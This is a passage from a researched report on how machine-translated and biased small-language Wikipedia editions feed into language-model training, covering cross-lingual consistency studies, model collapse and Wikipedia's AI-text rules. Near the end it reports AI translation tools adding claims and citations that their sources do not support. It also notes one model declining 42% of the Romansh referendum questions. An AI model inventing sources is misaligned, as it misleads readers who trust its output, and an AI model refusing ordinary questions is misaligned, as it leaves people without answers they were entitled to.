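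Odd errors are the easiest to trace, because a correct answer could have come from many sources. The Cebuano article on *Veronica alaskensis*, for example, names "Amp;" as a botanist. A model that repeated this must have learned it from that article, a copy of it, or a page with the same software fault.

### Same question, different language

Researchers have measured whether models give the same factual answers in different languages. For *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) assembled 60,000 facts from Wikidata, a database connected to Wikipedia, with matching questions in 12 languages. They describe a common failure where a model trained mostly on English has the knowledge but does not reliably express it in other languages. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) reports similar instability in four openly available models. In that study,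 researchers asked each question 20 times per language with varied wording and compared how often each answer came up, which is more informative than comparing single replies.

A wrong answer in a small language may not come from an error in an article in that language. If a model learned a false figure from a stub, it should give that figure repeatedly. If it learned the right figure from English text but can't retrieve it in Cebuano, its wrong answers should vary more.

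Agreement between languages also depends on accuracy, as *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) points out. A model that is always right will always agree with itself. More generally, if each question has one right answer and the model gets a share *a* of them right in both of two languages, it must agree with itself on at least

2*a* − 1

of the questions. At 90% accuracy, the answers match at least 80% of the time, however separately the model has stored its knowledge of the two languages. At 50% accuracy, they might never match. The researchers therefore compare pairs of answers separately according to whether both are right, one is right or both are wrong. Two identical wrong answers are the most interesting to someone tracing an error, because they suggest a shared source.

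Some questions have no single right answer. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked 11 models in 12 languages about 21 inventions and discoveries that more than one country claims, and collected about 76,000 answers. For each answer, a language model other than the one that wrote it recorded which inventors were named. Spotting a name is much easier than grading Bashkir, and two models doing this task agreed 98% of the time. The table shows how often answers named some of the claimants.

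| Claimant | Invention | Claimant's language | Named in that language | Named in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov | radio | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng | printing | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont | airplane | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Choe Yun-ui | printing | Korean | 71% | 59% |
| Antonio Meucci | telephone | Italian | 89% | 83% |
| The Wright brothers | airplane | English | 99% | 98% |

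A Russian speaker is therefore much more likely to hear of Popov, but will nearly always hear of Guglielmo Marconi too. Fewer than 1% of the answers about radio presented a single inventor as settled fact. Later researchers have overstated the result by saying that models credit the radio to Popov in Russian and to Marconi in English.

To test whether Wikipedia might explain the pattern, Guey and colleagues also added the size of each claimant's article in each language to their statistical model. Without article size, asking in the claimant's own language multiplied the odds of naming that person by 1.59, which would raise a 50% chance to 61%. With article size included, it multiplied the odds by 1.50, which would raise a 50% chance to 60%. Article size had no clear effect of its own.

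This is some evidence against the idea that models simply repeat the claims in the longest article. But length is a crude measure, since a long article on Popov might support his claim or reject it. The researchers also note that a single encyclopedia article is a small part of a model's Russian training data, and that they could not measure the rest. Nine of the 12 languages are European, and all of them have plenty of text outside Wikipedia.

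### The argument about values

Alshahrani and colleagues argue that template translation misrepresents Egyptians as well as their dialect. A couple of users filled the Egyptian Arabic edition with subjects and descriptions from English Wikipedia, so this content doesn't come from Egyptians writing about what they know and care about. The researchers expect models trained on the edition to give answers that don't fit Egyptian culture, and they list Jais, AraMUS and JASMINE as Arabic models whose developers used Wikipedia dumps.

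Translation software can also add its own distortions. Arabic marks gender in many places where English does not, so the software has to choose whether an English "doctor" is a man or a woman. Alshahrani and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Stanovsky and colleagues, who found that popular translation systems were prone to gender-biased errors in all eight languages they tested. A reviewer who knew the doctor's gender could correct a wrong choice, but nobody reviewed these articles.

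The argument is strongest on what the edition leaves out. Many of its articles explain astronomical terms. These articles express few opinions, but they reduce the share of articles on Egyptian food, music or politics. The effect on models can only be inferred, because Alshahrani and colleagues measured the text and did not test any models for values. A model could also acquire foreign values through the transfer from English that Nicholas and Bhatia describe, even without translated Wikipedia articles.

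### How differently editions describe the same thing

If translated articles carry over the viewpoint of the original, removing them should change how much editions differ. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (Chen, August 2026) includes a check of this kind. Chen collected the opening sections of articles on 150 concepts, such as temple, censorship and DNA, from 20 editions. Some articles were missing or too short, which left 2,799.

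Chen used LaBSE, a program that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, even in different languages. Chen then averaged the lists for an article's sentences to get one list for the article. The distance *d* between two articles is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their lists, a standard measure that is 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction.

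LaBSE handles some pairs of languages better than others, so Chen needed a baseline. He used 30 fairly neutral concepts, including chemical elements, colors and common animals. For a concept *c* in languages *i* and *j*, the calibrated distance is

*e*(*c*, *i*, *j*) = *d*(*c*, *i*, *j*) − (average *d* of the neutral concepts in *i* and *j*).

The baseline distance was 0.107 for Persian and Indonesian but 0.389 for Hindi and Chinese. A distance of 0.40 between two articles on temples would therefore be ordinary for Hindi and Chinese (0.01 above the baseline) but very large for Persian and Indonesian (0.29 above). The table gives averages over all language pairs for LaBSE and two similar programs.

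| Subject | LaBSE | MPNet | CMLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | +0.034 | +0.010 | +0.004 |
| Politics | +0.005 | −0.026 | −0.042 |
| Popular culture | −0.009 | −0.019 | −0.041 |
| Science and technology | −0.024 | −0.032 | −0.063 |

With all three programs, editions differed most on religion and least on science. But religion was clearly above the baseline only with LaBSE, so the ranking of topics is more reliable than the size of the differences. Results for politics varied by concept. Under LaBSE, articles on censorship were far apart (+0.108), while those on democracy were unusually close (−0.068).

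Chen then looked for articles created by bots or with Wikipedia's Content Translation tool. He flagged 44 of the 106 Swahili articles (41.5%), compared with 13.3% of all the articles he audited. Leaving out the flagged articles changed the figure for religion only from +0.034 to +0.032.

This check is too weak to show that translated articles hardly affect how an edition describes religion.

- **Few articles came out.** Chen audited 889 of the 2,799 articles, covering five editions fully and 15 concepts in each of the others. The flagged ones come to about 118, or 4% of the whole collection.
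- **Swahili counts for little in the average.** The 20 languages form 190 pairs, and Swahili is in 19 of them. If the Swahili figure had moved by 0.02, which is more than half of its value, the overall average would have moved by only 0.002.
- **The baseline may hide the effect.** If people translated the Swahili articles on temples and on copper from English, both would be closer to the English versions. Subtracting one distance from the other would cancel much of the change.
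- **The flags miss a lot.** They don't detect text that someone translated elsewhere and pasted in. The Egyptian Arabic edition was not in the study, but most of its articles would probably have escaped too, since their creators used ordinary accounts.

The study also compares only subjects that many editions cover, so it can't measure what is missing. Of the 150 concepts, 44 had no usable Swahili article. Distance shows how much two editions differ on a subject but not how, so a large distance could mean that they disagree or that they emphasize different sides of it.

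Chen checked whether bots and translations had produced the overall difference on religion, and found reasonable evidence that they had not. Measuring how translation affects the Swahili edition would require a separate comparison of its translated and original articles with their English counterparts.

### Bias that people write themselves

An edition can be biased even without bots and translations. For much of the 2010s, a group of nationalist administrators controlled the Croatian edition. They blocked editors who disagreed with them, and articles played down the crimes of the Ustasha, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War. Volunteers removed the group's leading members in 2020 and 2021, and the Wikimedia Foundation published a critical assessment of what had happened in 2021.

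Fluent speakers wrote these Croatian articles, so the articles would have passed the tests that work on Cebuano or Greenlandic, as well as a grammar check by a Croatian speaker. A reviewer has to know the history to judge them. Model builders who use an old dump of Croatian Wikipedia still get the articles from those years.

Less extreme cases can be hard to see without comparing editions, because an article's selection of facts can be slanted even if each fact is true. Chen cites *InfoGap* (2024), in which Samir and colleagues broke about 2,700 biographies of LGBT people into separate facts and compared them in English, French and Russian. The Russian edition included a disproportionate number of facts that reflected badly on the subject.

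An edition's viewpoint also depends on who can edit it. China blocks Wikipedia, so the Chinese edition relies mainly on contributors in Taiwan, Hong Kong and overseas. A model trained on it would learn from few people who live in mainland China.

### Do models hold different opinions in different languages?

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, had models vote on 48 Swiss referendums, for which the government publishes official voter information in German, French, Italian and Romansh. Romansh has about 60,000 regular speakers, roughly as many as Greenlandic. The table shows how often some of the models gave the same answer in every language they answered in.

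| Model | Same answer in all languages |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% |

A model that answered by coin toss would give the same answer in all four languages on 12.5% of the votes. GPT-5.4 was much more consistent than that, but this may partly be because it had memorized the results. Its votes in German matched the real result 97.9% of the time, and a model that has memorized the results can give the same answer in any language. Barmettler found no significant drop in the match with real results for votes held after each model's release, though there were few such votes.

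Mistral answered yes to 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh. It declined to answer 42% of the Romansh questions, so the 82% comes from about 28 answers. Counting the refusals as no would lower it to about 48%. The differences between the models' German and French answers did not resemble those between German-speaking and French-speaking voters. If the models had absorbed each community's politics from its texts, one would expect some resemblance.

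Other studies disagree about how to explain such shifts. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) attributes them to leanings that a model picks up separately in each language during training. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which covers 14 languages, a change of language moved models by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on a political map, but a model playing a left-wing libertarian still came out as one in every language. The researchers think that models share one political map across languages and that differences in wording shift the results slightly.

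Even small shifts between languages can change how models rank. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati and Ciappa (2026) gave five models a political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French. Four or five of the ten pairs of models swapped places in the ranking when the language changed from English. The pattern remained with independent translations, so a poor official translation can't fully explain it.

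The evidence that each language's own texts influence models is stronger for disputes between countries. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 24 sensitive issues. When the countries in a dispute spoke different languages, the models tended to support the side whose language the question was in. This resembles the result for Popov. National newspapers, textbooks and forums could produce this pattern as easily as Wikipedia could.

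All of these researchers put questions to finished models, which had learned from many kinds of text at once. Guey and colleagues tested a Wikipedia measure directly, but only article size and only for inventors. The idea that translated articles influence a model's opinions is therefore still a plausible inference.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

Training otherwise identical models with and without the suspect articles would test the link directly. If Swahili speakers had sorted the articles in Swahili Wikipedia into sound and suspect ones, a developer could repeat the three-way comparison from the filtering experiments with text-generating models. All three models would be trained on the same English and Swahili web pages. One would also get the whole Swahili edition, another the edition without the suspect articles (the *trimmed* model), and the third a random selection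 of articles with the same total length as the trimmed edition (the *control* model).

The difference between the trimmed and control models would measure the effect of the suspect articles. The models should train on the text they share in the same order, and copies of the suspect articles on other websites also have to be removed from the web pages used for training.

To help trace what the models learn, the developer could add invented facts, such as a made-up village and its population, to some of the suspect articles before training. A model that gives that population figure can only have learned it from those articles. Other factual questions should cover real errors in the suspect articles, and famous subjects on which English text gives the right answer.

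For opinions, Swahili speakers should write the questions, because translated questions could bring in the same foreign emphasis that the experiment is meant to detect. Some should be about subjects that the suspect articles cover, such as religion, and others about subjects that they don't. The test needs many questions, because with 48, as in the Swiss study, the margin of error on a share near one-half is about 14 percentage points, which is too large to detect a five-point shift.

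The developer should ask the questions both before and after training the models to behave as chatbots, because this training could hide an earlier difference between them. Barmettler considers it the most likely reason that models from different companies have such similar politics. The answers then go to Swahili speakers who don't know which model wrote them.

If the trimmed and control models answered differently about the invented village but gave the same opinions, the suspect articles would have taught the model facts without noticeably changing its views. If the opinions differed only on the subjects those articles cover, the case against translated articles would be much stronger. The same design would suit Croatian, with one model trained on articles from a 2019 dump and the other on later versions of the same articles.

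## Whether model output returns to the next training set

A model that has learned faulty Greenlandic from Wikipedia can translate more articles into faulty Greenlandic, and its users can publish them on Wikipedia. In September 2025 MIT Technology Review described this as a "doom spiral" for vulnerable languages. It is a feedback loop, and it requires four things to happen:

1. People publish model output in a small edition.
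2. Dataset builders collect that text.
3. Developers train a new model on it.
4. The new model translates worse than it would have without that text.

Much of the bad text in small editions came from people and bots rather than from such a loop. Lsjbot filled in sentences that Johansson and his wife had written, and the American teenager wrote his Scots by hand. Even Wikipedia's first bot created articles, according to *Machines in the Margins* (2025). Models can train on this text and pick up its faults, but no model wrote it, so a worse model would not produce more of it. The Egyptian Arabic articles are a partial exception, because much of their text came from Google Translate, which was itself trained on text.

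### What editors did with a better translator

The best evidence on publication comes from a change to Wikipedia's Content Translation tool. In January 2019 the Wikimedia Foundation added Google Translate to the services that can draft a translation in the tool, which had until then relied on less accurate ones such as Apertium and Yandex. *The AI Democratization Paradox* (Zhu and Walker, 2026) treats this change as a natural experiment, an outside event that affects some groups but not others.

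The researchers followed 132 editions from 2017 to 2020. Google Translate became available in 78 of them in January 2019 and in another 12 by August 2020. It did not cover the languages of the other 42, which served as the comparison group. The researchers used this group and each edition's own past to estimate how many translated articles the 90 would have published without Google Translate, then compared the estimates with the actual numbers.

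Before the change, each edition gained an average of about 85 translated articles a month. Google Translate added 71 a month over the whole period and 119 a month by the last six months, an increase of 139% over the earlier average. The share of articles that people translated without a machine draft fell from about 20% to less than 10%. The estimate looks sound because the two groups had followed similar trends before 2019, and the researchers found no effect when they repeated the analysis with August 2018 as a false date for the change.

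Zhu and Walker conclude that quality did not suffer, but their measures provide little evidence about the language of small editions. One measure is the share of translated articles that editors later deleted, which fell after the change. The researchers calculated it for all editions together because the monthly figures for small ones vary too much. In 2017 and 2018, 50 editions received 95% of all translations, so the other 82 hardly affect the overall rate. If the deletion rate fell from 4% to 3% in those 50 editions and rose from 4% to 8% in the rest, the overall rate would still fall, to 3.25%. A low deletion rate is also hard to interpret in an edition where nobody knows the language well enough to spot a bad article.

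The other measure is a quality score that a program calculates from features such as references, sections, length and images. This score rose slightly. The program has to work in every language, so it doesn't check grammar or word choice, and a well-referenced article in meaningless Greenlandic could score highly.

The largest tenth of editions, by number of articles, editors or readers, gained three to four times as many extra translations as medium-sized editions and more than ten times as many as the smallest. They gained more even relative to their size. The quality of Google's translations did not explain the pattern, so Zhu and Walker attribute it to editors, existing articles and readers. It is somewhat reassuring that most of the additional machine translation went to editions with people who could correct it. Editors also chose what to translate with some care. Women were the subjects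 of 37% of the translated biographies, compared with 18% of the biographies in English Wikipedia.

But relatively few translations can make up much of a small edition's text. Even before Google Translate arrived, translated articles made up 15% to 20% of the Lao, Punjabi and Hakka Chinese editions. In a 2026 audit, Chen flagged 41.5% of the Swahili articles checked, 15% of those in Hindi and at most 7% in most European editions. These figures combine bot articles with translations, and Chen identified bots only by their usernames, so the share of model output is uncertain.

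The natural experiment's sample also leaves out some of the worst cases. Zhu and Walker excluded editions where the number of translations in a month jumped to more than 20 times its usual level, because this suggested bots or organized campaigns. That makes sense in a study of ordinary editors, but dataset builders need to know about sudden surges of machine translations. The tool's records also omit anything that people translated elsewhere and pasted in, as they seem to have done in Greenlandic.

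The most direct evidence for the smallest editions is still the Language Committee's decision on Greenlandic and the estimates for Inuktitut and four African languages. This evidence is less precise than the natural experiment, but it comes from people who looked at the articles. It leaves little doubt that people publish uncorrected model output in some small editions.

### Articles that chatbots wrote

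Chatbots are now another source of model output. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) looked for chatbot text in articles that people created in August 2024. They used two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, and set each to flag about 1% of articles from before March 2022, when few people were writing with language models.

GPTZero flagged 156 of 2,909 new English articles, or 5.4%, as AI-generated. Subtracting the expected false alarm rate of 1% leaves 4.4%, which the researchers treat as a minimum because detectors also miss some AI text. Binoculars flagged 96 articles, 45 of which GPTZero had also flagged. Rates in French, German and Italian were lower, although neither detector works as well outside English.

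The researchers read the 45 articles that both detectors had flagged. Eight advertised things such as small businesses or websites, and another eight pushed a political viewpoint. Others seemed to come from people who knew their subject and used a model to help them write. English Wikipedia's editors had already put warnings on most of the 45 and later deleted some of the articles.

The 4.4% estimate is more than two years old, covers only new articles and includes no small edition, so it is not a reliable guide to Greenlandic or Swahili, where the rate could be higher or lower. Detectors can also mistake translations for original AI writing. Binoculars flagged 57 Italian articles by one contributor, who had noted that they were translations from French.

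By 2026 people were also using newer AI systems to translate. Holwerda (2026), in *“AI” translations are ruining Wikipedia*, quotes a report by the news site 404 Media that Wikipedia's editors had restricted several contributors who were paid for translating articles with AI. The AI had introduced errors into the translations. The quoted passage gives no number of articles, so it is evidence that this happens but not of how often.

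### How quickly an edition can fill up

Invented figures can illustrate how much difference review makes. Suppose an edition starts with 4,500 sound articles and 500 bad machine translations, and people add 200 sound articles and 800 bad translations each year. In one scenario, nobody reviews anything. In the other, editors delete half of the bad translations in the edition at the end of each year.

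| Year | Bad share without review | Bad share with review |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 22% | 12% |
| 2 | 30% | 13% |
| 3 | 36% | 13% |
| 4 | 41% | 13% |
| 5 | 45% | 13% |

Without review, the share of bad translations keeps rising toward 80%, their share among new articles. Review keeps it near 13% and, by the fifth year, requires editors to delete about 15 articles a week, which a few people who know the language could manage.

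In this example, the bad share of the unreviewed edition rose from 10% to 45% even though the translation software did not change in quality. A growing share of bad text is therefore not evidence of a feedback loop, since it can grow because people keep publishing translations of the same poor quality. If the software improved so that half of the 800 yearly translations were sound, the bad share after five years without review would be 25%.

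### What dataset builders collect

Builders who download a Wikipedia dump will almost certainly collect its machine translations too, since the usual filters remove few of them.

Model output also reaches training sets through the rest of the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The pages came from 71 snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. In the last snapshot, about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited, and the share was growing by about 8 percentage points a year.

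The study put the share at 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. It corrected both figures for detector errors, but the correction is much less certain for the pages without English. On labeled text in other languages, its main detector caught only 36.3% of AI writing. Most of that AI writing came from 2023 models, and more than half of the non-English pages in the sample were in languages that none of the labeled collections covered. The researchers warn against applying the 36.3% to any single language.

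Suppose the detector flags 7% of the pages in some language and never flags human writing by mistake. The true share of AI-written pages is then 7% divided by the fraction of AI-written pages that the detector catches.

| AI text that the detector catches | True share of AI text |
|---|---|
| 70% | 10% |
| 36% | 19% |
| 10% | 70% |

Nobody knows which row applies to Swahili or Greenlandic. The 17% is a reasonable estimate for the non-English web as a whole, which is mostly in large languages, but it is almost no guide to a small one. The study also leaves out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, which would exclude many stubs.

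Machine translation was common on the web well before chatbots. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) studied 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages from pages Common Crawl collected between 2017 and 2020. It grouped sentences that were translations of one another and counted the languages in each group. Human translation is expensive, so a sentence that appears in ten languages is more likely to be machine translated.

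Thompson and colleagues used a program to score the quality of the translations. The scores fell steadily as the number of languages a sentence appeared in rose, from an average of 74.5 for two languages to 68.3 for eight or more. Translated sentences in the ten languages with the most text appeared in 4.0 languages on average, compared with 8.6 for the ten languages with the least. From this they conclude that machines produced most of the translated text in the smaller languages, and that it makes up a large part of all web text in those languages.

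The first conclusion is better supported than the second. The researchers could calculate how much of a language's web text is translated only for the 54 largest of the 90 languages, because they lacked total sentence counts for the rest. They also scored quality only for translations among English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. A crawler that follows links between versions of the same page may find more translations than a random sample of the web would. All 90 languages are common on the web, so the result does not extend to languages that had no translation software at the time.

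The translated text was also poor in content. The researchers looked up short sentences that appeared in many languages, and most came from low-effort articles, such as one with six tips for new boat owners. Someone had apparently written these articles in English and translated them in bulk for advertising money. A developer who collects web pages instead of using a bad Wikipedia edition may therefore end up with more machine translation, about less useful subjects.

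Developers of training sets can remove some machine-translated text. Thompson and colleagues suggest discarding sentences that appear in many languages. The developers of ParaCrawl, a collection of translated web text, told them that a few simple rules for spotting common translation plug-ins removed most of the text collected in some small languages. These rules would miss machine translations pasted into Wikipedia articles, because they look for traces that plug-ins leave in a web page's code.

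### What happens to a model trained on model output

Developers have certainly trained some models on polluted editions, as Google did with mBERT. But the loop requires the text to reach the programs that people use for translation. The companies behind the main commercial programs probably train on some of it, since they need whatever text they can find in small languages, but outsiders cannot confirm this because the companies generally do not disclose their training data.

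Researchers call the effects of training models on the output of earlier models *model collapse*. Shumailov and colleagues published a well-known account of it in *Nature* in 2024, and *Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes the two stages they distinguished. In early collapse, models lose the rare parts of the original text. In late collapse, their output becomes narrow and repetitive and no longer resembles the original.

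Rare words disappear first because of chance. Suppose a word occurs in one of every 1,000 sentences. The first model learns this frequency exactly, and each later model trains only on 1,000 sentences written by the one before it. There is a 37% chance that the first model's sentences don't include the word, in which case no later model learns it. The chance that the word has disappeared rises to 63% after three rounds and 84% after ten. This would be a serious problem for Greenlandic, where most words are rare.

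In practice, though, developers rarely discard the old text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that models no longer collapsed when they trained on the original data plus all later model output. The reason is easiest to see with a model that learns a single number, such as the average sentence length in a language. The first model estimates it from a sample of human text and is slightly off by chance. It then generates a sample of the same size, with lengths that vary around its estimate, and the next model learns from that sample.

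If each new sample replaces the old one, every round adds a new random error of the same typical size. If the samples accumulate, the *k*th sample is only 1/*k* of the total, so its random error counts for only 1/*k* as much. The expected squared error after *k* rounds, as a multiple of the first model's, is then

1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/*k*².

| Models trained so far | Squared error if new text replaces old | Squared error if text accumulates |
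|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, which explains the title of *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024). By the hundredth model, human text makes up only 1% of the total, but the error has almost stopped growing. *Position* (2025), which addresses the wider dispute, likewise concludes that keeping a fixed share of human text is enough to prevent collapse but is not always necessary.

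*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches a less hopeful conclusion, presenting a proof that harm generally persists in mixed data unless the share of model output shrinks toward zero. The two results are compatible because *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* examines whether errors grow without limit, while *Strong Model Collapse* compares mixed training data with an equal amount of entirely real data. It finds the mixed data worse, but a developer working on Greenlandic does not have that much real data to use instead.

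The definition of synthetic data in *Strong Model Collapse* also suits small Wikipedias better, because it covers any data that differs systematically from the real data, and translation software makes the same mistakes repeatedly. The table above assumes that each model's errors are random. Suppose instead that every model writes sentences that average one word longer than those it learned from. If new text replaces old, the tenth model's sentences are ten words too long on average. If text accumulates, they are only 2.9 words too long, but the error keeps growing and reaches 5.2 words by the hundredth model.

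New human text puts a limit on this kind of error. If half of every training set is new human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the error levels off at two words. If only 1% is human, it levels off at 100 words. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable when model output completely replaces real data, but emphasizes that keeping even 1% of real data changes the outcome. In this example, 1% stops the error from growing forever but is far too little to keep it small.

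Old articles in a Wikipedia edition normally stay online when people add new ones. This should protect an edition like Yorùbá or Swahili better than the most alarming experiments suggest. Greenlandic had less protection, because keeping old text helps only if that text was good, and people who did not know the language had written nearly all of the early articles.

Translation also differs from the usual collapse experiments in two helpful ways. The software starts from an article that someone wrote in another language, so the subject matter does not narrow with each round. When a fluent editor corrects the draft, the published article contains new information about how people use the language.

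### Is translation getting worse?

Machine translation has generally improved, although the term "doom spiral" suggests that it deteriorates with each round. Thompson and colleagues write that translation software improved dramatically over the decade before their study, while machine translations were accumulating on the web, but that it still fell short of human quality. Zhu and Walker cite tests in which Google's neural system made 55% to 85% fewer errors than its predecessor when translating between major languages.

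Those figures are for large languages, but small ones have also benefited, at least in coverage. Google Translate became available for 12 more of the editions in Zhu and Walker's sample between June 2019 and August 2020, and it now covers Greenlandic, which previously had only experimental translators. Even a poor translator can be much better than none. Much of the bad translation on the web today also comes from older software, so it is a poor guide to the quality of what current models write.

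This progress is strong evidence against a spiral that affects small languages in general. Translation into some of them might still be better without the polluted text, because better design, more computing power and transfer from related languages can also improve a translation system, and these gains could hide the damage from a few thousand bad articles.

Only the last of the four claims therefore lacks direct evidence, namely that a new model translates worse because its training text included earlier model output. The closest experiment is by Velasco and Roque, whose Indonesian models learned almost no detectable grammar from translated text alone. But those models went through a single round of training and did not translate anything, and models that trained on native text afterward did better.

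Direct evidence would come from training otherwise identical translators with and without the suspect articles, as in the experiment proposed for Swahili. If the translator trained with the suspect articles did worse, researchers could add its translations to the training text for another round to see whether the damage grows or levels off.

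## Choosing what to do about a damaged edition

Editors of a damaged edition want an encyclopedia that people can read, while dataset builders want examples of how people write the language. Each group can decide what to do without the other's permission. Editors can keep articles that a builder excludes, as with the Cebuano stubs, and a builder can keep using articles that editors deleted years ago.

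### What editors can do, and who decides

Repair keeps whatever is good in an edition, and anyone can start on it, but it takes the most work. The Scots edition had at least 20,000 articles to rewrite. At half an hour each, that is 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. Leaving bad articles online in the hope that someone will improve them is unlikely to work. Research cited in *Machines in the Margins* found that more than half of Wikipedia's articles never improve in quality.

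Bulk deletion is much faster. Only administrators can delete pages, normally after the edition's editors have agreed on which ones to remove, but with a bot they can delete thousands in a day. The main drawback is that good text is deleted too.

An edition's editors can also refuse to approve a bot or ask for stricter limits in the Content Translation tool. This takes little work, but it slows down careful translators and does nothing about articles that are already there.

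Closing an edition is the last resort, and the Language Committee decides whether to do it. The committee refused to close the Cebuano edition, which had local editors trying to improve the articles, but agreed to close the Greenlandic edition, which had almost no local editors. After a closure, anyone who wants to revive the edition has to build a group of editors in the Incubator and apply again.

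None of these measures affects copies that people have already downloaded. Wikipedia's license lets anyone keep and republish its text, and a trained model doesn't change when an article in its training data is removed. Model developers benefit from a clean-up only if they download a new dump and retrain.

### English Wikipedia's rules on AI text

English Wikipedia's earlier guideline only barred people from using a language model to write new articles from scratch. Many editors saw it as a placeholder, according to Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026). On 20 March 2026, editors replaced it with a rule against using these models to generate or rewrite article text. Reports of problems with AI text had been overwhelming editors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Quartz gives the vote as 40 to 2, and Particle.news'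 *English Wikipedia Bans AI-Written Article Text, With Narrow Exceptions* as 44 to 2.

Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes the two exceptions to the ban. Editors may ask a model to suggest basic corrections to their own writing, as long as it adds no content and they review the changes. They may also use a model to translate an article from another edition, if they know the source language well enough to check the result.

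Wikipedia's guideline on these translations also requires the finished article to represent its sources fairly and cite a reliable one for any claim that readers are likely to challenge. Editors should keep the raw translation outside the encyclopedia itself while they work on it, and must immediately label it as machine-translated text that needs review by someone skilled in both languages.

In August 2025, English Wikipedia began allowing editors to remove suspected AI articles by speedy deletion, which skips the usual discussion of about a week. *Again and Again* (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026) reports that a year later editors amended the criteria to cover "unambiguously LLM-generated pages" and added technical signs for recognizing them. Enforcement still depends on people reading the articles, because detectors are unreliable.

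### When paid translators added false claims

404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports translation errors even in the English Wikipedia, which has plenty of reviewers. The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a nonprofit, pays people to translate Wikipedia articles using language models. Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor, checked the first few translations on a list and found errors in several. A draft about a French noble family cited a book page that doesn't mention the family. An article on the 1879 French Senate election had gained paragraphs whose sources were unrelated to the text.

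Editors decided not to ban OKA's translations. Instead, a translator who receives four valid warnings within six months for adding content that the cited source doesn't support will be blocked after another such error. Editors may then delete that translator's contributions without checking each one, unless another editor takes responsibility for them.

A job advertisement offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, or about $2.30 an hour for the full 40, and listed an expected output of 5 to 20 articles a week. Jonathan Zimmermann, who founded OKA, replied that there is no fixed quota, that people review the translations, and that some of the worst cases came from translators working unusually fast. OKA has since added a second language model to compare each translation with the original. This model may catch a swapped source but can also miss errors, and Zimmermann agrees that it can't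 replace human checking.

Fluent readers of a small edition could easily approve articles like these, because the fault is in the facts and sources rather than the language. To catch it, they would need to open the cited book, which may not be available in their language or country.

### Rules for smaller editions

Each Wikipedia edition makes its own rules, and Particle.news reports that the Spanish edition is stricter than the English one. English Wikipedia requires translators to know the source language, and thousands of other editors can see whether the English is any good. Copying that rule would not be enough for most small editions. Someone who translates an English article into Greenlandic probably knows English well but may not know Greenlandic. A small edition therefore needs a rule that translators must know its language, and at least one person who can tell whether they do.

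Small editions now share one safeguard. Since 8 October 2026, the visual editor in every Wikipedia edition has by default warned users who paste text with hidden traces of a major chatbot. The warning may catch some pasted translations like those Wehr suspected in Greenlandic. But users can ignore it, and the check presumably misses text that comes from an ordinary translation website or has lost its hidden traces.

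### Inari Saami and Nawat

Inari Saami, a language of northern Finland, has only a few hundred speakers, far fewer than Greenlandic, but MIT Technology Review's 2025 article on vulnerable languages presents its Wikipedia edition as a success. The edition has several thousand articles, and a fluent speaker checks each one. Local schools use it, and teachers ask for simple pages on subjects they want to cover. Its editors often have to coin words for modern subjects, and young people look up these words on the site.

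The editors care more about quality than article counts, and they know that their readers include teachers and pupils, who are likely to notice mistakes. By contrast, nobody who knew Scots was reading most of the American teenager's articles. Other editions may find this approach hard to copy because few languages have such an organized group of speakers and schools.

Nawat, an Indigenous language of El Salvador, is a more recent case. Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* reports that the 2024 census counted 1,135 native speakers. The edition spent 16 years in the Incubator, much of that time dormant, before gaining official status in January 2026. To qualify, it needed menus and other interface text in Nawat and a core group of volunteers likely to keep it going.

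The volunteers came from Timumachtikan Nawat ("We Learn Nawat"), a collective of native speakers, including elders, and people who had learned the language later. Its workshops taught people to edit, translate the interface and create new words. The edition now has more than 1,000 articles, including one on the woman who wrote the first Nawat dictionary.

Some contributors are learners, including a woman in Morocco who took the collective's online classes, so builders who want to train on the edition should ask whether native speakers review the learners' articles. Sources are also hard to find, because Nawat speakers have traditionally passed on their knowledge orally. But builders can ask a group that knows the language about both issues, which was hardly possible with the Greenlandic edition.

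### Abstract Wikipedia

The Wikimedia Foundation has a different plan for editions with few editors. In Abstract Wikipedia, contributors write an article once in a language-independent form, and software turns it into sentences in the reader's language.

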